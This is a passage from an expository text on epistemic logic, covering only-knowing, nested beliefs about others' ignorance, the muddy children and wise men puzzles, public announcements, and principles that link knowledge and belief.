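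In this picture, if all Ann knows is p, her state consists of the four pairs whose world is w. Bob believes p in some of them and not in others, so she believes neither that he believes p nor that he doesn't. O_a describes only Ann's own ignorance, including her ignorance about Bob. To have a belief about his ignorance, she needs either a description of all that he knows or a default assumption about him.

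### The secret

Halpern and Lakemeyer's standard example uses a default. Ann has a secret, g, and assumes that Bob doesn't know it unless she knows that he does. In symbols, her default is

δ = ¬B_a B_b g → ¬B_b g.

Suppose that δ is all she knows. Belle and Lakemeyer derive her belief about Bob as follows:

1. O_a δ → B_a δ (definition of O_a)
2. O_a δ → N_a B_b g (definition of O_a, since ¬δ implies B_b g)
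3. N_a B_b g → ¬B_a B_b g (covering axiom, since ¬B_b g is consistent)
4. ¬B_a B_b g → B_a ¬B_a B_b g (negative introspection)
5. O_a δ → B_a ¬B_a B_b g (lines 2, 3 and 4)
6. O_a δ → B_a ¬B_b g (lines 1 and 5, distribution)

Suppose Ann learns that Bob has found out. Then all she knows is δ ∧ B_b g, so she believes B_b g, and the default no longer applies because its "if" part is false. Her belief has changed, but the logic is monotonic. The formula O_a δ → B_a ¬B_b g is still a theorem, but O_a δ is no longer true of her. O_a δ and O_a(δ ∧ B_b g) exclude each other, whereas with an ordinary operator we could only add to what Ann knows.

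However, only knowledge overrides the default, not suspicion. Suppose Ann finds her letter on the floor and knows that either Bob has found out her secret or the wind blew the letter off the table. She doesn't know that Bob knows the secret, so by the default she concludes that he doesn't, and therefore that the wind moved the letter. Someone with a real secret would probably be less quick to rule Bob out.

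### Two derivations for the letter

We can now derive Ann's belief without the premise that whoever hasn't seen the letter doesn't know p. Let β describe everything Bob knows, including that he hasn't seen the letter, and assume that β is consistent with ¬p.

1. O_b β → N_b ¬β (definition of O_b)
2. N_b ¬β → N_b(β → p) (distribution, since ¬β implies β → p)
3. N_b(β → p) → ¬B_b(β → p) (covering axiom, since β ∧ ¬p is consistent)
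4. ¬B_b(β → p) → ¬B_b p (distribution, since p implies β → p)
5. O_b β → ¬B_b p (lines 1 to 4)
6. B_a O_b β → B_a ¬B_b p (necessitation and distribution, line 5)

Nobody can know p without believing it, so if Ann believes O_b β, she also believes ¬K_b p. Here the negation comes from the logic, at line 3. Ann thinks that β leaves p open because Bob has not seen the letter, but the proof does not use that fact.

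One objection is that people hardly ever know everything that someone else knows. Ann could not list everything Bob knows about Amsterdam, let alone about everything else. We can weaken the premise by letting her consider many candidates for β, provided that none of them implies p. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because her reason for excluding the candidates that imply p would have to be that Bob doesn't know p.

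The default in the secret example gives defenders of only-knowing a better reply, since it requires a complete description of what Ann knows and none of what Bob knows. Let δ now be the default for p, and suppose that all Ann knows is δ ∧ p ∧ ¬s, where s means that Bob has seen the letter. Line 2 of the secret derivation becomes O_a(δ ∧ p ∧ ¬s) → N_a((p ∧ ¬s) → B_b p). The covering axiom still applies, because Bob's not believing p is consistent with p ∧ ¬s. So Ann doesn't believe that Bob believes p. By the default she then believes that he doesn't, and therefore that he doesn't know p:

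O_a(δ ∧ p ∧ ¬s) → B_a ¬K_b p.

In this version we again supply the negation ourselves, in the "then" part of δ. The covering axiom establishes only the "if" part, which is about Ann. But δ is a better premise than "if Bob has not seen the letter, he does not know p". If Ann learns that the sender told Bob p, the earlier premise leaves her with contradictory beliefs, whereas the default δ lets her change her mind.

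We also have to describe all that Ann knows. If Ann is a person, this is as hopeless as describing all that Bob knows. But the logic was designed for programs, whose knowledge is a stored set of sentences that we can inspect, so O_a is a realistic premise for them. For a human Ann, the derivation is better read as a model that leaves out everything irrelevant to the letter.

### Nesting depth and common knowledge

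A level-k state in Belle and Lakemeyer's 2010 logic determines nested beliefs only up to depth k. Level 2 is enough for B_a B_b p, but B_a B_b B_a p needs level 3. For any single sentence we can choose a high enough level, and raising the level further never changes whether that sentence is valid. So the limit causes no problems if an agent's knowledge base is finite and contains no common knowledge. But no level is high enough for C p, because it implies nested beliefs of every depth.

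Belle and Lakemeyer (2015), in *Only Knowing Meets Common Knowledge*, solve this by giving each agent an infinite sequence of states, one for every level. Each state must agree with the one before it and add one more layer of beliefs about others. They prove that the new logic has the same valid sentences as the old one wherever C doesn't occur. Several results concern the two notions together:

- If all Ann knows is p, then p is not common knowledge, because she has no idea what Bob believes.
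- It can't be common knowledge that q is all Bob knows. If it were, he would know that Ann knows that he knows q, and so he would know more than q. (This assumes consistent beliefs, since people who believed everything would believe this too.)
- It is possible that all Bob knows is q ∧ C q. Both parts are needed because C stands for common belief here, and C q doesn't imply q.

Given the last result, we can improve the description of Bob. The scene in the room is public, so β should contain ¬s ∧ C ¬s and not merely ¬s. This β is still consistent with ¬p, so the argument for his ignorance is unaffected. But Ann and Bob can't have common knowledge that β is all he knows, because Bob would then know that Ann knows this about him, and β doesn't imply that she does. We can therefore derive Ann's belief from a complete description of Bob, but we can't use that description as a public premise. On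 the operator view, by contrast, we could derive common knowledge of Bob's ignorance from the two public premises.

Belle and Lakemeyer also use the logic to solve the muddy children puzzle without listing what the children don't know. However, they gave no axioms for the combined logic. The definition also may not be final, since *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge* argues that all existing combinations of the two miss some essential properties of only-knowing.

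### Proper epistemic knowledge bases

We have seen that reasoning about several agents' nested beliefs is PSPACE-complete even without C. *Efficient Reasoning in Multiagent Epistemic Logics* (Lakemeyer and Lespérance, 2012) makes this reasoning faster by restricting what a program can store. Let M_b φ mean that Bob considers φ possible, or equivalently ¬B_b ¬φ. A proper epistemic knowledge base is a set of belief literals, each a string of B's and M's followed by a simple sentence or its negation. "Ann believes that Bob does not believe p" is a belief literal, since we can write it as B_a M_b ¬p.

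The program first puts the knowledge base into a normal form, which combines everything each agent believes and adds it to each thing the agent considers possible. For example, B_a p and M_a q become B_a p and M_a(q ∧ p). This step can lengthen the knowledge base exponentially in the depth of nesting, but for arbitrary sentences the increase can be double-exponential in their length. The program then answers queries by looking them up piece by piece, much as in a database. This takes at most quadratic time in the size of the normal form, and a simple index makes it faster.

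A "yes" from the program is always correct, but it sometimes answers "don't know" for sentences that do follow. With an empty knowledge base, for example, it answers "don't know" when asked whether anyone who believes p also believes p ∨ q, although this is valid. Lakemeyer and Lespérance prove that the answers are complete for queries without hidden logical puzzles of this kind.

In the letter example, a knowledge base containing only B_a p yields "don't know" both for B_a B_b p and for B_a M_b ¬p. We therefore have to store Bob's ignorance, just as we had to supply it as a premise before, unless we add a closed-world assumption about what he believes. The restriction also excludes disjunctions, so we can't store Bob's belief that Ann knows whether she has an invitation. This is a serious loss, because even Lakemeyer and Lespérance's opening example needs such a belief. In it, Bob has forgotten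 which client to call and asks his secretary because he knows that she knows. He can't say which client she has in mind, so his knowledge about her is also a disjunction. Lakemeyer and Lespérance list "knowing whether" and common knowledge among the most useful extensions.

Planning is a natural application because plans often depend on who knows what. Moore points out that being able to dial a telephone is no use to someone who doesn't know the number, so a good plan may have to begin with looking it up. If the number has to come from another person, the planner must also reason about what that person knows. Christian Muise and colleagues showed in 2015 how to translate planning problems with nested beliefs into problems for ordinary planning programs, by treating each belief literal up to a fixed depth as a separate fact. The fixed depth keeps the translation finite, but the number of facts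 grows quickly with depth. With one simple sentence and two agents, and never the same agent twice in a row, there are 8 belief literals with one operator, 16 with two and 32 with three. The number grows faster with more agents.

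## Ignorance in the wise men and muddy children puzzles

Unlike Bob in the letter story, who says nothing about what he knows, people in two classic puzzles say aloud that they don't know something, and others learn from it. In the wise men puzzle, a king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of three wise men and tells them that at least one spot is white. He then asks repeatedly whether they know the colour of their own spot. They answer "no" twice and "yes" the third time. In the muddy children puzzle, a father tells his children that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, and keeps asking whether any of them knows if their own is muddy. Each child can see every forehead except their own. If k children are muddy, those k children all answer "yes" the k-th time he asks.

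*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026) traces such puzzles through two centuries of publications. According to a summary of the study by Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, the earliest version appeared in France in the early nineteenth century, and later ones appeared in Germany, in Japan in 1941 and in the United States in 1942.

A belief about someone else's ignorance can come from an axiom, a model, an announcement or a default, and the puzzles contain examples of all four.

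### Two muddy children

Let Ann and Bob be the children, both muddy. Let m_a mean that Ann is muddy and m_b that Bob is, and let K_b describe what Bob knows when the father first asks. Bob answers "no". Ann then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen a clean face, remembered that at least one of them is muddy, and answered "yes". In symbols:

1. K_a K_b(m_a ∨ m_b) (Ann knows that Bob knows that at least one is muddy)
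2. K_a(¬m_a → K_b ¬m_a) (Ann knows that Bob would see it if she were clean)
3. K_a ¬K_b m_b (Ann knows that Bob does not know that he is muddy)
4. (K_b(m_a ∨ m_b) ∧ K_b ¬m_a) → K_b m_b (distribution and necessitation for Bob)
5. K_a((K_b(m_a ∨ m_b) ∧ K_b ¬m_a) → K_b m_b) (necessitation, line 4)
6. K_a(¬m_a → K_b m_b) (lines 1, 2 and 5)
7. K_a m_a (lines 3 and 6)

Lines 1 to 3 are the only premises. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define the modal depth of a formula as the largest number of operators nested inside one another. All three premises have depth two. Ann doesn't need to know anything about what Bob knows about her knowledge, so common knowledge is far more than she needs.

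The father's statement provides line 1. Before he speaks, Ann and Bob each know that at least one of them is muddy, because each sees mud on the other. But Ann thinks she might be clean, and if she were, Bob would see no mud and would not know that anyone was muddy. So although both already know what the father tells them, Ann learns from his statement that Bob knows it too.

*Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, describes two ways in which the father could fail to make his statement public. In the first, he tells each child privately. Ann then doesn't know that he has told Bob, so line 1 is false. In the second, he also tells each child privately, but each child has hidden a microphone on every other child. The chapter points out that the children still lack common knowledge of his statement. With only two muddy children, however, Ann can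 still complete the derivation, because she hears the father tell Bob and line 1 is therefore true.

### More children

With a third muddy child, Cath, the microphones are no longer enough. Ann now has to reason about what Bob would conclude from Cath's answer. Apart from the premises about who can see whom, she needs:

- K_a K_b K_c(m_a ∨ m_b ∨ m_c)
- K_a K_b ¬K_c m_c, where K_c describes what Cath knows at the first question
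- K_a ¬K_b m_b, where K_b now describes what Bob knows at the second

Suppose Ann were clean. Bob would see this and know that Cath saw it too. He would know that if he were clean as well, Cath would have answered "yes" at once. Since she didn't, he would know by the second question that he was muddy. He still says "no", so Ann is muddy. The first premise has depth three, and the microphones don't provide it, because Ann doesn't know that Bob has a microphone on Cath.

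In general, k muddy children need a premise of depth k. Let p now stand for "at least one child is muddy". *Introduction and Overview* states that before the father speaks, E^(k−1) p is true and E^k p is not, and that E^k p would be enough for the muddy children to work out the answer. The father's public statement makes C p true, which is more than they need. Without the statement, the children would answer "no" forever. Nobody could answer "yes" to the first question however the mud was distributed, so the "no" answers would give them no new information, and they would be in the same position at the second question.

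The children must also be truthful and able to see, hear and reason, and they need nested knowledge of these facts. If Ann considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that Cath didn't hear the father, Ann can't answer "yes" to the third question. Most authors make the convenient assumption that all of this is common knowledge, but *Evaluations of Epistemic Components for Resolving the Muddy Children Puzzle* (Kline 2012) solves the three-child puzzle without any common knowledge, in a logic that allows only shallow nesting.

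### When Bob is slow or insincere

The derivation for two children uses neither the truth axiom nor introspection, so we can replace every K with B:

B_a B_b(m_a ∨ m_b), B_a(¬m_a → B_b ¬m_a) and B_a ¬B_b m_b together imply B_a m_a.

The third premise now requires only that Ann believe Bob's "no" is sincere. If she believes that he believes he has no such belief, then she must also believe that he has none, by positive introspection and consistency for Bob.

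Now suppose that Ann is in fact clean and only Bob is muddy. Bob sees her clean face and has everything he needs to answer "yes", but he answers "no". There are two ways this could happen:

- Bob is slow. He hasn't yet put the two facts together, so his "no" is honest and ¬B_b m_b is true. Line 4 of the derivation is false of him, because he doesn't believe everything that follows from his beliefs.
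- Bob is insincere. He has worked out that he is muddy but doesn't want to admit it. Line 4 is true of him, but ¬B_b m_b is false.

Either way, Ann wrongly concludes that she is muddy. The version with knowledge rules out both cases. A slow Bob is impossible because the logic makes him omniscient, and if Bob is lying, Ann can't know that he doesn't know he is muddy. But Ann may not be able to tell an honest, quick Bob from a slow or lying one. As *Introduction and Overview* points out, if she doesn't know that he is telling the truth, she can't answer "yes", even if he is.

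In the traditional version of the wise men puzzle, the king rewards the first man to name his colour, so the winner has to reason about how fast his colleagues think. John McCarthy avoided formalising this in *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (1987) by having the king repeat his question instead. The rounds make it clear when each man has answered, but we still have to assume that nobody needs longer than one round to think.

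### Explaining the first "no"

Ann's derivation starts from Bob's answer, so she doesn't have to explain why he didn't know. Someone solving the puzzle from outside has to predict that answer, so they need a reason to think Bob is ignorant at the start.

If Bob answered "yes", Ann would normally conclude that she is clean, because he could have worked out that he is muddy only from seeing a clean face. But this assumes that he had no other way to find out, which Ann would need a reason to believe. If he had passed a mirror, he would answer "yes" even if Ann were muddy, and her conclusion would then be false. The mirror does not affect what she concludes from an honest "no".

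#### McCarthy's axioms

McCarthy (1975), in *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle*, took the wise men's ignorance as an axiom. He introduced a fictitious person called FOOL, and whatever FOOL knows, FOOL knows that everyone knows. FOOL knows that at least one spot is white and that each man can see the others' spots. Two more axioms cover the men's ignorance. The third man knows that the second knows that the first doesn't know his own colour, and the third man knows that the second doesn't know his own. These have the same form as the two premises about ignorance for Ann, Bob and Cath. From all these axioms, a 134-line computer-checked proof derives that the third man knows his spot is white.

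In a note added in 1977, McCarthy reported that Chris Goad had found axioms for stating that a person knows only what follows from certain facts. One could use them to prove the first two men's ignorance "rather than assuming it", though McCarthy thought the system unsatisfactory in other ways.

*Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* also proves the men's ignorance, using axioms that refer directly to possible worlds. If a man's spot could be a certain colour, given what he sees and what the king has said, he considers possible some world in which it is that colour. If he sees another white spot, his own could be either colour, so he doesn't know which it is. When the men learn something, they stop considering the worlds in which it is false. McCarthy could then prove each "no" before the final "yes". The assumption about ignorance is now more general. The men jointly know that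 none of them knows anything beyond what he can see and what the king told them.

The second puzzle in the same paper shows how much one can derive from such an assumption. Someone chooses two numbers from 2 to 99 and tells Mr. S their sum and Mr. P their product. Mr. P says he doesn't know the numbers. Mr. S replies, "I knew you didn't know. I don't know either." Mr. P then knows them, and after that so does Mr. S. The numbers are 4 and 13. Mr. S knows only that they add up to 17, so he considers seven pairs possible, from 2 and 15 to 8 and 9. Each pair shares its product with another pair. For example, 4 × 13 is also 2 × 26. Mr. S therefore knows that Mr. P can't identify the numbers from their product, whichever pair is right. This follows from arithmetic and the assumption that each man knows only one number.

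In *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, McCarthy (1997) criticises Levesque's only-knowing operator because we need to be able to say "all I know about the value of x is …", not just "all I know is …". This seems right, and it partly answers the objection that nobody could list everything Bob knows. To predict Bob's "no", we only need a complete list of his information about his own forehead.

#### Defaults

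A default doesn't even require that list to be complete. Konolige developed a method of inferring ignorance from limited information and applied it to the wise men. McCarthy describes a later example of the same kind by Sarit Kraus, Donald Perlis and John Horty. They asked how President Bush could conclude that he didn't know whether Gorbachev was standing or sitting, and that Gorbachev didn't know whether Bush was standing or sitting. Nobody has told Bush what Gorbachev can see. Like Ann with her secret, Bush has no reason to think otherwise, so he assumes that Gorbachev doesn't know.

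#### Artemov on models

Most textbook solutions use a model, which for Ann and Bob has four worlds: both muddy, only Ann muddy, only Bob muddy, and both clean. Ann can't tell apart two worlds that differ only in whether she is muddy, and the same is true of Bob. We can see from the model that neither knows whether they themselves are muddy, and that each knows the other doesn't know.

In *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, Artemov (2022) argues that this procedure often adds facts to the story. In his opening example, a coin has landed heads, and Alice can see it but Bob can't. His students usually draw two worlds, one with heads and one with tails, that only Bob can't tell apart. In this model, Alice knows that Bob doesn't know that the coin shows heads. But the description doesn't imply this, because it leaves open what she knows about him. Our two-world model of the letter added K_a ¬K_b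 p in the same way.

Artemov calls a description complete if, for every sentence in the language, it implies either the sentence or its negation. He proves that a consistent description is complete if and only if it has an exact model, meaning one in which the true sentences are exactly those the description implies. "Ann and Bob both know p" is incomplete because it doesn't settle whether Bob knows that Ann knows p. "p is common knowledge" is complete if p is the only simple sentence. Artemov thinks that most descriptions are incomplete. He gives no count, but this is plausible given that even a description as simple as "both know p" is incomplete.

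The muddy children puzzle passes. Artemov describes the children's initial situation by two assumptions, both common knowledge:

1. Each child knows whether each of the others is muddy.
2. No child knows whether they themselves are muddy.

Together with a statement of who is actually muddy, these assumptions form a complete description, and the usual model is an exact model of it. This justifies the model, but only because the children's ignorance is already assumed in assumption 2. That assumption is stronger than the story's statement that the children can't see their own foreheads.

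In another version of the puzzle, the father announces exactly how many children are muddy, and each child immediately knows whether she is muddy. The story doesn't specify whether the children knew before, so the description is incomplete and has no exact model. The solution is still easy because it doesn't depend on anyone's earlier ignorance. If the father says "two", a child who sees one muddy forehead knows that her own is the second, and a child who sees two knows that she is clean.

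Artemov's second objection is that solving the puzzle with a model assumes that the children know the model. Artemov (2016) explains in *Knowing the Model* that, by the rule for K, Ann knows whatever is true at every world she considers possible. But something could be true at all those worlds without her being aware of it, unless she also knows what the worlds are like. For Bob to know what Ann knows, he must know that she knows what the worlds are like, and so on for further levels of nesting. Artemov says that, strictly speaking, the model solves a different puzzle, about robots programmed to reason about that model.

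#### A reply from those who use models

Van Benthem (2002), in *One is a Lonely Number*, proves a result that people who reason with models can use in reply. For every finite model and world, there is a single formula, containing C, that is true there and in no essentially different model. (Two models count as the same if no formula can tell them apart.) For the letter, with p as the only simple sentence, this formula does the job:

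p ∧ C((K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) ∧ ¬K_b p ∧ ¬K_b ¬p).

So we can treat a drawing of two worlds as shorthand for this formula. Anyone who doubts the drawing can check whether the story supports each part of the formula. Artemov accepts a similar point when he compares models to the figures in a geometry proof, where we learn not to rely on features of the figure that the axioms don't support. This would explain why people who use models usually get the right answers.

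The reply is a good defence of models as a notation, and drawing a model is often easier than writing out a proof. (For large groups the proof can be easier, since the usual model for n children has 2ⁿ worlds, while Artemov's description grows only with the square of n.) But Bob's ignorance is still an assumption, because ¬K_b p is inside C in the formula for the letter.

### Announcements that end ignorance

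Artemov's two assumptions describe the children before the father speaks. We can't add "it is common knowledge that at least one of us is muddy" as a third. With two muddy children, the three assumptions would give us all the premises of the earlier derivation, so Ann would know that she was muddy, which contradicts assumption 2. The father's statement changes what is true about the children's knowledge, and our logic has to represent that change.

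Public announcement logic does this for announcements that are true and that everyone trusts completely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* names the muddy children among its standard examples. A public announcement of A removes from the model every world where A is false. The formula [A!]φ means that φ is true after a truthful announcement of A. Van Benthem gives an axiom that reduces knowledge after the announcement to knowledge before it:

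[A!]K_a φ ↔ (A → K_a(A → [A!]φ)).

If A is true, Ann will know φ after the announcement of A if and only if she already knows that φ would hold after a truthful announcement of A.

For Ann and Bob, the father's statement removes the world where both are clean. In the world where only Ann is muddy, she now knows it, because she sees Bob's clean forehead. In the world where only Bob is muddy, he knows it. When both answer "no" at the same time, they rule out these two worlds as well, so only the world where both are muddy is left. What they have jointly announced is

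¬(K_a m_a ∨ K_a ¬m_a) ∧ ¬(K_b m_b ∨ K_b ¬m_b).

(*Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) uses the same formula with a third part for Cath.) It was true when they said it, but it is now false because both know that they are muddy. Van Benthem points out that simple facts become common knowledge when they are truthfully announced in public, but sentences about what people know may not.

An announcement of ignorance doesn't always end the speaker's ignorance, however. Suppose that only Bob answers. His "no" removes the world where only he is muddy. In the two worlds left, either both are muddy or only Ann is, so Ann now knows that she is muddy. But Bob can't tell these worlds apart, so he still doesn't know whether he is muddy, and this is now common knowledge. If Ann then says that she knows, this doesn't help him, because she would know in both worlds. He needed a "no" from her.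 McCarthy noticed a related unfairness when the king questions the wise men one after another.

### What Ann can believe but not share with Bob

In the letter example, Ann can believe the sentence

p ∧ ¬K_b p: "I have an invitation, and Bob does not know it."

This is true at the actual world w in the original two-world model, and w is the only world Ann considers possible, so she even knows it. Logicians call such sentences Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Bob can't know this one:

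1. K_b(p ∧ ¬K_b p) (assumption)
2. K_b p (line 1)
3. K_b ¬K_b p (line 1)
4. ¬K_b p (line 3, truth axiom)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so the assumption is false. Everyone in a group knows whatever is common knowledge in it, so p ∧ ¬K_b p can't be common knowledge in any group that includes Bob.

The same holds if we replace knowledge with belief throughout. If Bob believed p ∧ ¬B_b p, he would believe p, and so by positive introspection believe that he believed p. He would also believe that he did not believe p, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. But he can consistently believe p ∧ ¬K_b p if he realises that his belief in p is only a hunch.

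If Ann says to Bob, "I have an invitation, and you don't know it", she tells the truth, but the announcement removes the world v, where she has no invitation. Bob then knows p, which makes the second half of her sentence false. He can still infer that her sentence was true when she said it. For the same reason, the public premises of the letter example can't include p. Those premises imply that ¬K_b p is common knowledge, and if p were common knowledge too, Bob would know it.

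### Choosing between an axiom, a model, an announcement and a default

Suppose Ann learns, before anyone answers, that Bob has passed a mirror and knows that he is muddy. As in the letter example, this contradicts an axiom about his ignorance, such as Artemov's assumption 2, but only overrides a default assumption that he is ignorant. No world in the usual model represents the new situation, so we need a different model. If Ann had been relying only on what Bob would say, she has nothing to withdraw.

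Three questions should therefore decide the matter in a particular case. Has Bob said that he doesn't know? If so, his word is the best basis, provided that there is evidence that he is sincere and has had time to think. If he hasn't spoken, is the description complete? A completeness proof like Artemov's makes the model and the axioms interchangeable, and without one it is safer to reason from the axioms. Finally, could Ann learn something that would show her to be wrong about Bob? Then a default is better than an axiom. (Which of these is closest to what people actually do is a separate question, for experiments.)

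The letter story favours a default because Bob hasn't spoken, the description is incomplete, and Ann could easily find out that the sender has talked to him. But Bob could make the default unnecessary by asking Ann what the letter says. As van Benthem points out, someone who asks an ordinary question conveys that he doesn't know the answer and that he thinks the other person may. Some questions, such as a teacher's to a class, don't convey this, so Ann would still have to judge why Bob was asking.

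## Mixing knowledge and belief

Most of our derivations for the letter start from knowledge and end with belief. The last step relies on a principle linking the two, either the axiom K_a φ → B_a φ or, in DCEC, rule R2. The step fails without such a principle, because S5 covers only knowledge and KD45 covers only belief. Even together, they allow a model in which Ann knows that Bob doesn't know p but believes that he does.

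Logicians have considered three main principles to connect the two operators:

- Entailment, K φ → B φ: people believe what they know.
- Awareness of belief, B φ → K B φ: people know what they believe.
- Strong belief, B φ → B K φ: people who believe something believe that they know it.

Strong belief suits convictions but not hunches. When the prankster persuaded Bob that the letter was about the lecture, Bob thought he knew this. But if Bob believes p and realises that he doesn't know it, under strong belief he also believes that he does know it, so his beliefs are inconsistent. When Halpern discusses the principle in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), he therefore has certainty in mind, or roughly belief with probability 1.

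### The collapse

Each of these principles looks harmless, but entailment and strong belief can't both be added to S5 and KD45. Here is the proof, for a single agent:

1. B p → B K p (strong belief)
2. B K p → ¬B ¬K p (consistency of belief)
3. K ¬K p → B ¬K p (entailment, applied to ¬K p)
4. ¬B ¬K p → ¬K ¬K p (line 3)
5. ¬K ¬K p → K p (negative introspection for knowledge)
6. B p → K p (lines 1, 2, 4 and 5)

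Line 6 and entailment together make belief equivalent to knowledge, so by the truth axiom nobody has a false belief. Halpern credits the argument to Wolfgang Lenzen (1978).

Applied to the deceived Bob, the proof gives him contradictory beliefs. He believes ¬p, and so believes that he knows it. But ¬p is false, so he doesn't know it. By negative introspection he knows that he doesn't know it, and since knowledge entails belief, he believes this too. So he believes both that he knows ¬p and that he doesn't.

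The proof works for any sentence in place of p, including sentences about other people. For Ann's belief about Bob, it gives

B_a ¬K_b p → K_a ¬K_b p,

and the truth axiom then gives ¬K_b p. But if Bob is secretly watching through the hidden camera, Ann believes that he doesn't know what the letter says, and she is wrong. The collapsed logic turns her mistake into knowledge, so it can't describe this story at all. Similarly, if she believed that the sender had told Bob, it would follow that Bob knew. The derivation of B_a ¬K_b p from the two public premises would still go through, so we could easily use these axioms for the letter without noticing that anything was wrong.

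### Ways to block it

The proof uses four assumptions besides ordinary modal logic. Giving up consistency would be a poor solution, because everyone with a mistaken belief would then have contradictory beliefs. Each of the other three has defenders.

#### Giving up negative introspection for knowledge

Lenzen chose this option, as did Philippe Lamarre and Yoav Shoham in 1994. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call negative introspection the most debatable of the S5 axioms. The case of the deceived Bob is a good reason to doubt it even apart from the collapse.

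Robert Stalnaker's system shows what one can keep. It combines positive introspection and the truth axiom for knowledge with all three linking principles, consistency of belief, and the principle that people know what they don't believe (¬B φ → K ¬B φ). As *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* explains, belief is then definable from knowledge:

B φ ↔ ¬K ¬K φ.

In this system, Bob believes φ if and only if, for all he knows, he knows φ. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* derives the left-to-right half of this equivalence from lines 1, 2 and 4 of the collapse proof. For the other half, suppose that Bob doesn't believe φ. Then he knows that he doesn't believe it. He also knows that knowledge entails belief, so he knows that he doesn't know φ.

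Knowledge is still more than true belief. In a model with three worlds, suppose p is true at w1 and w3 and false at w2. Every world is accessible from itself, w2 and w3 are accessible from w1, and w3 is accessible from w2. At w3 Bob knows p. He therefore believes p at w1, where p is true, but he doesn't know it there because he can't rule out w2.

The drawback is that knowledge no longer corresponds to an equivalence relation, the property that makes S5 models so easy to draw and to use in computing and economics. This matters little for the letter, since the derivation from the public premises never uses negative introspection for knowledge. Stalnaker's system keeps all the KD45 principles for belief even if we also drop positive introspection for knowledge. If we instead define belief as ¬K ¬K and drop positive introspection, Bob can believe p and believe q without believing p ∧ q. The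 same paper argues that B doesn't mean subjective certainty in either weakened system, so it is less clear what the strong belief principle describes.

#### Giving up strong belief

Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann (1988), Yoram Moses and Shoham (1993), and Nir Friedman and Halpern (1994) keep S5 for knowledge and do without strong belief. Moses and Shoham, for example, take an agent to believe φ if the agent knows that some fixed assumption α implies φ. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* also combines S5 knowledge with a defeasible notion of belief. Halpern likes this approach best because such models are easy to build. Each has a set of worlds compatible with what the agent knows, and within it a smaller set compatible with what the agent believes.

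However, lines 2, 4 and 5 of the collapse proof don't use strong belief, and together they give B K p → K p, so nobody can wrongly think they know something. The deceived Bob can still believe the letter is about the lecture, but he has to realise that he doesn't know it, which is strange for someone who has been thoroughly fooled.

The restriction applies only to people's beliefs about their own knowledge. To derive B_a K_b p → K_b p in the same way, we would need ¬K_b p → K_a ¬K_b p at line 5, which would mean that Ann always knows when Bob doesn't know p. So Ann can still be wrong about what Bob knows, which we want to allow for in the letter example.

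#### Weakening entailment

Halpern explores a third solution, which keeps both S5 and strong belief but restricts entailment to sentences without K or B. He argues that the usual reasons for thinking that knowledge entails belief concern ordinary facts. If knowledge is justified true belief, for instance, entailment is trivial, but it isn't clear what would justify Bob's belief that he doesn't know p. Frans Voorbraak had earlier proposed logics that restrict entailment differently. In them, it holds for sentences about the agent's beliefs but not in general for ordinary facts.

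In Halpern's logic, we evaluate K differently inside B. To find out whether Bob believes that he knows ¬p, we treat the worlds compatible with his beliefs as the only ones compatible with his knowledge. Let p be true at w and false at v, as in our two-world model, and suppose that Bob can't rule out either world but believes that he is at v. Then he knows that he doesn't know ¬p. But if we treat v as the only possibility, he does know ¬p, so he doesn't believe that he doesn't know it. Line 3 of the proof therefore fails, and at w Bob can falsely believe ¬p while also believing that he knows it.

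This solution describes Bob better than the previous one, but the restriction would block the last step of our derivation for the letter, which applies entailment to ¬K_b p, a sentence that contains a K. We could try to allow sentences about other people's knowledge, but Halpern's logic has only one agent, so we would first have to show that allowing them doesn't cause the collapse in some other way.

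Even for ordinary facts, whether knowledge entails belief is open to dispute. Baumann (2019), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, distinguishes belief as such from the kind of belief that knowledge requires. The two often involve different degrees of conviction, so someone may have one without the other. Whether the entailment holds therefore depends on which of them B stands for.

### The truth axiom between persons

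For a single person, the truth axiom says only that the person's knowledge agrees with the facts. It has much stronger consequences for groups, as Bonanno and Nehring, in *Varieties of Interpersonal Compatibility of Beliefs* (1999), point out. One of them is:

K_a K_b p → K_a p.

By the truth axiom and necessitation, Ann knows that K_b p → p, so if she knows that Bob knows p, she knows p as well. For example, if she hasn't opened her letter but learns that Bob knows she has an invitation, then she knows that she has one.

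The corresponding principle for belief, B_a B_b p → B_a p, is invalid. If Ann has read her letter and heard about the prank, she believes that Bob believes the letter is about the lecture, but she doesn't believe it herself. Bonanno and Nehring explain the difference by noting that a truth axiom for everyone makes it common knowledge that nobody is wrong. This is plausible for knowledge, but for belief it would rule out thinking that someone else is mistaken.

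Lehrer and Samet (2024), in *Interpersonal Independence of Knowledge and Belief*, prove a much more general result. They call a sentence a description of Bob's beliefs if we can build it with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" from sentences that begin with B_b. They show that no description of one person's beliefs implies a description of another's, apart from trivial cases such as contradictions and theorems. Such implications do exist for knowledge. If Alice knows that the black horse won a race, then Bob doesn't know that it didn't. But a description of one person's knowledge is never equivalent to a description of another's, again apart from trivial cases.

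Therefore, no consistent description of Bob's beliefs, however detailed, implies B_a ¬B_b p. We also need a premise about Ann, and a common belief provides one because she holds it too.

### Common knowledge and common belief together

The completeness theorems for common knowledge we met on the operator view covered knowledge and belief separately. Bonanno and Nehring (2000), in *Intersubjective Consistency of Knowledge and Belief*, credit Kraus and Lehmann's 1988 paper with a completeness theorem for a system that combines them. The system has S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief, entailment, awareness of belief, and the usual axioms for both common knowledge and common belief. We can therefore use models to check what follows from premises about both knowledge and belief.

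Kraus and Lehmann also noted that the system doesn't need separate introspection axioms for belief. For positive introspection, if Bob believes φ, he knows that he does, so by entailment he believes that he does. For negative introspection, suppose he doesn't believe φ. Then he doesn't know that he believes it, and by negative introspection for knowledge, he knows that he lacks this knowledge. He also knows that if he believed φ, he would know that he did. So he knows, and therefore believes, that he doesn't believe φ.

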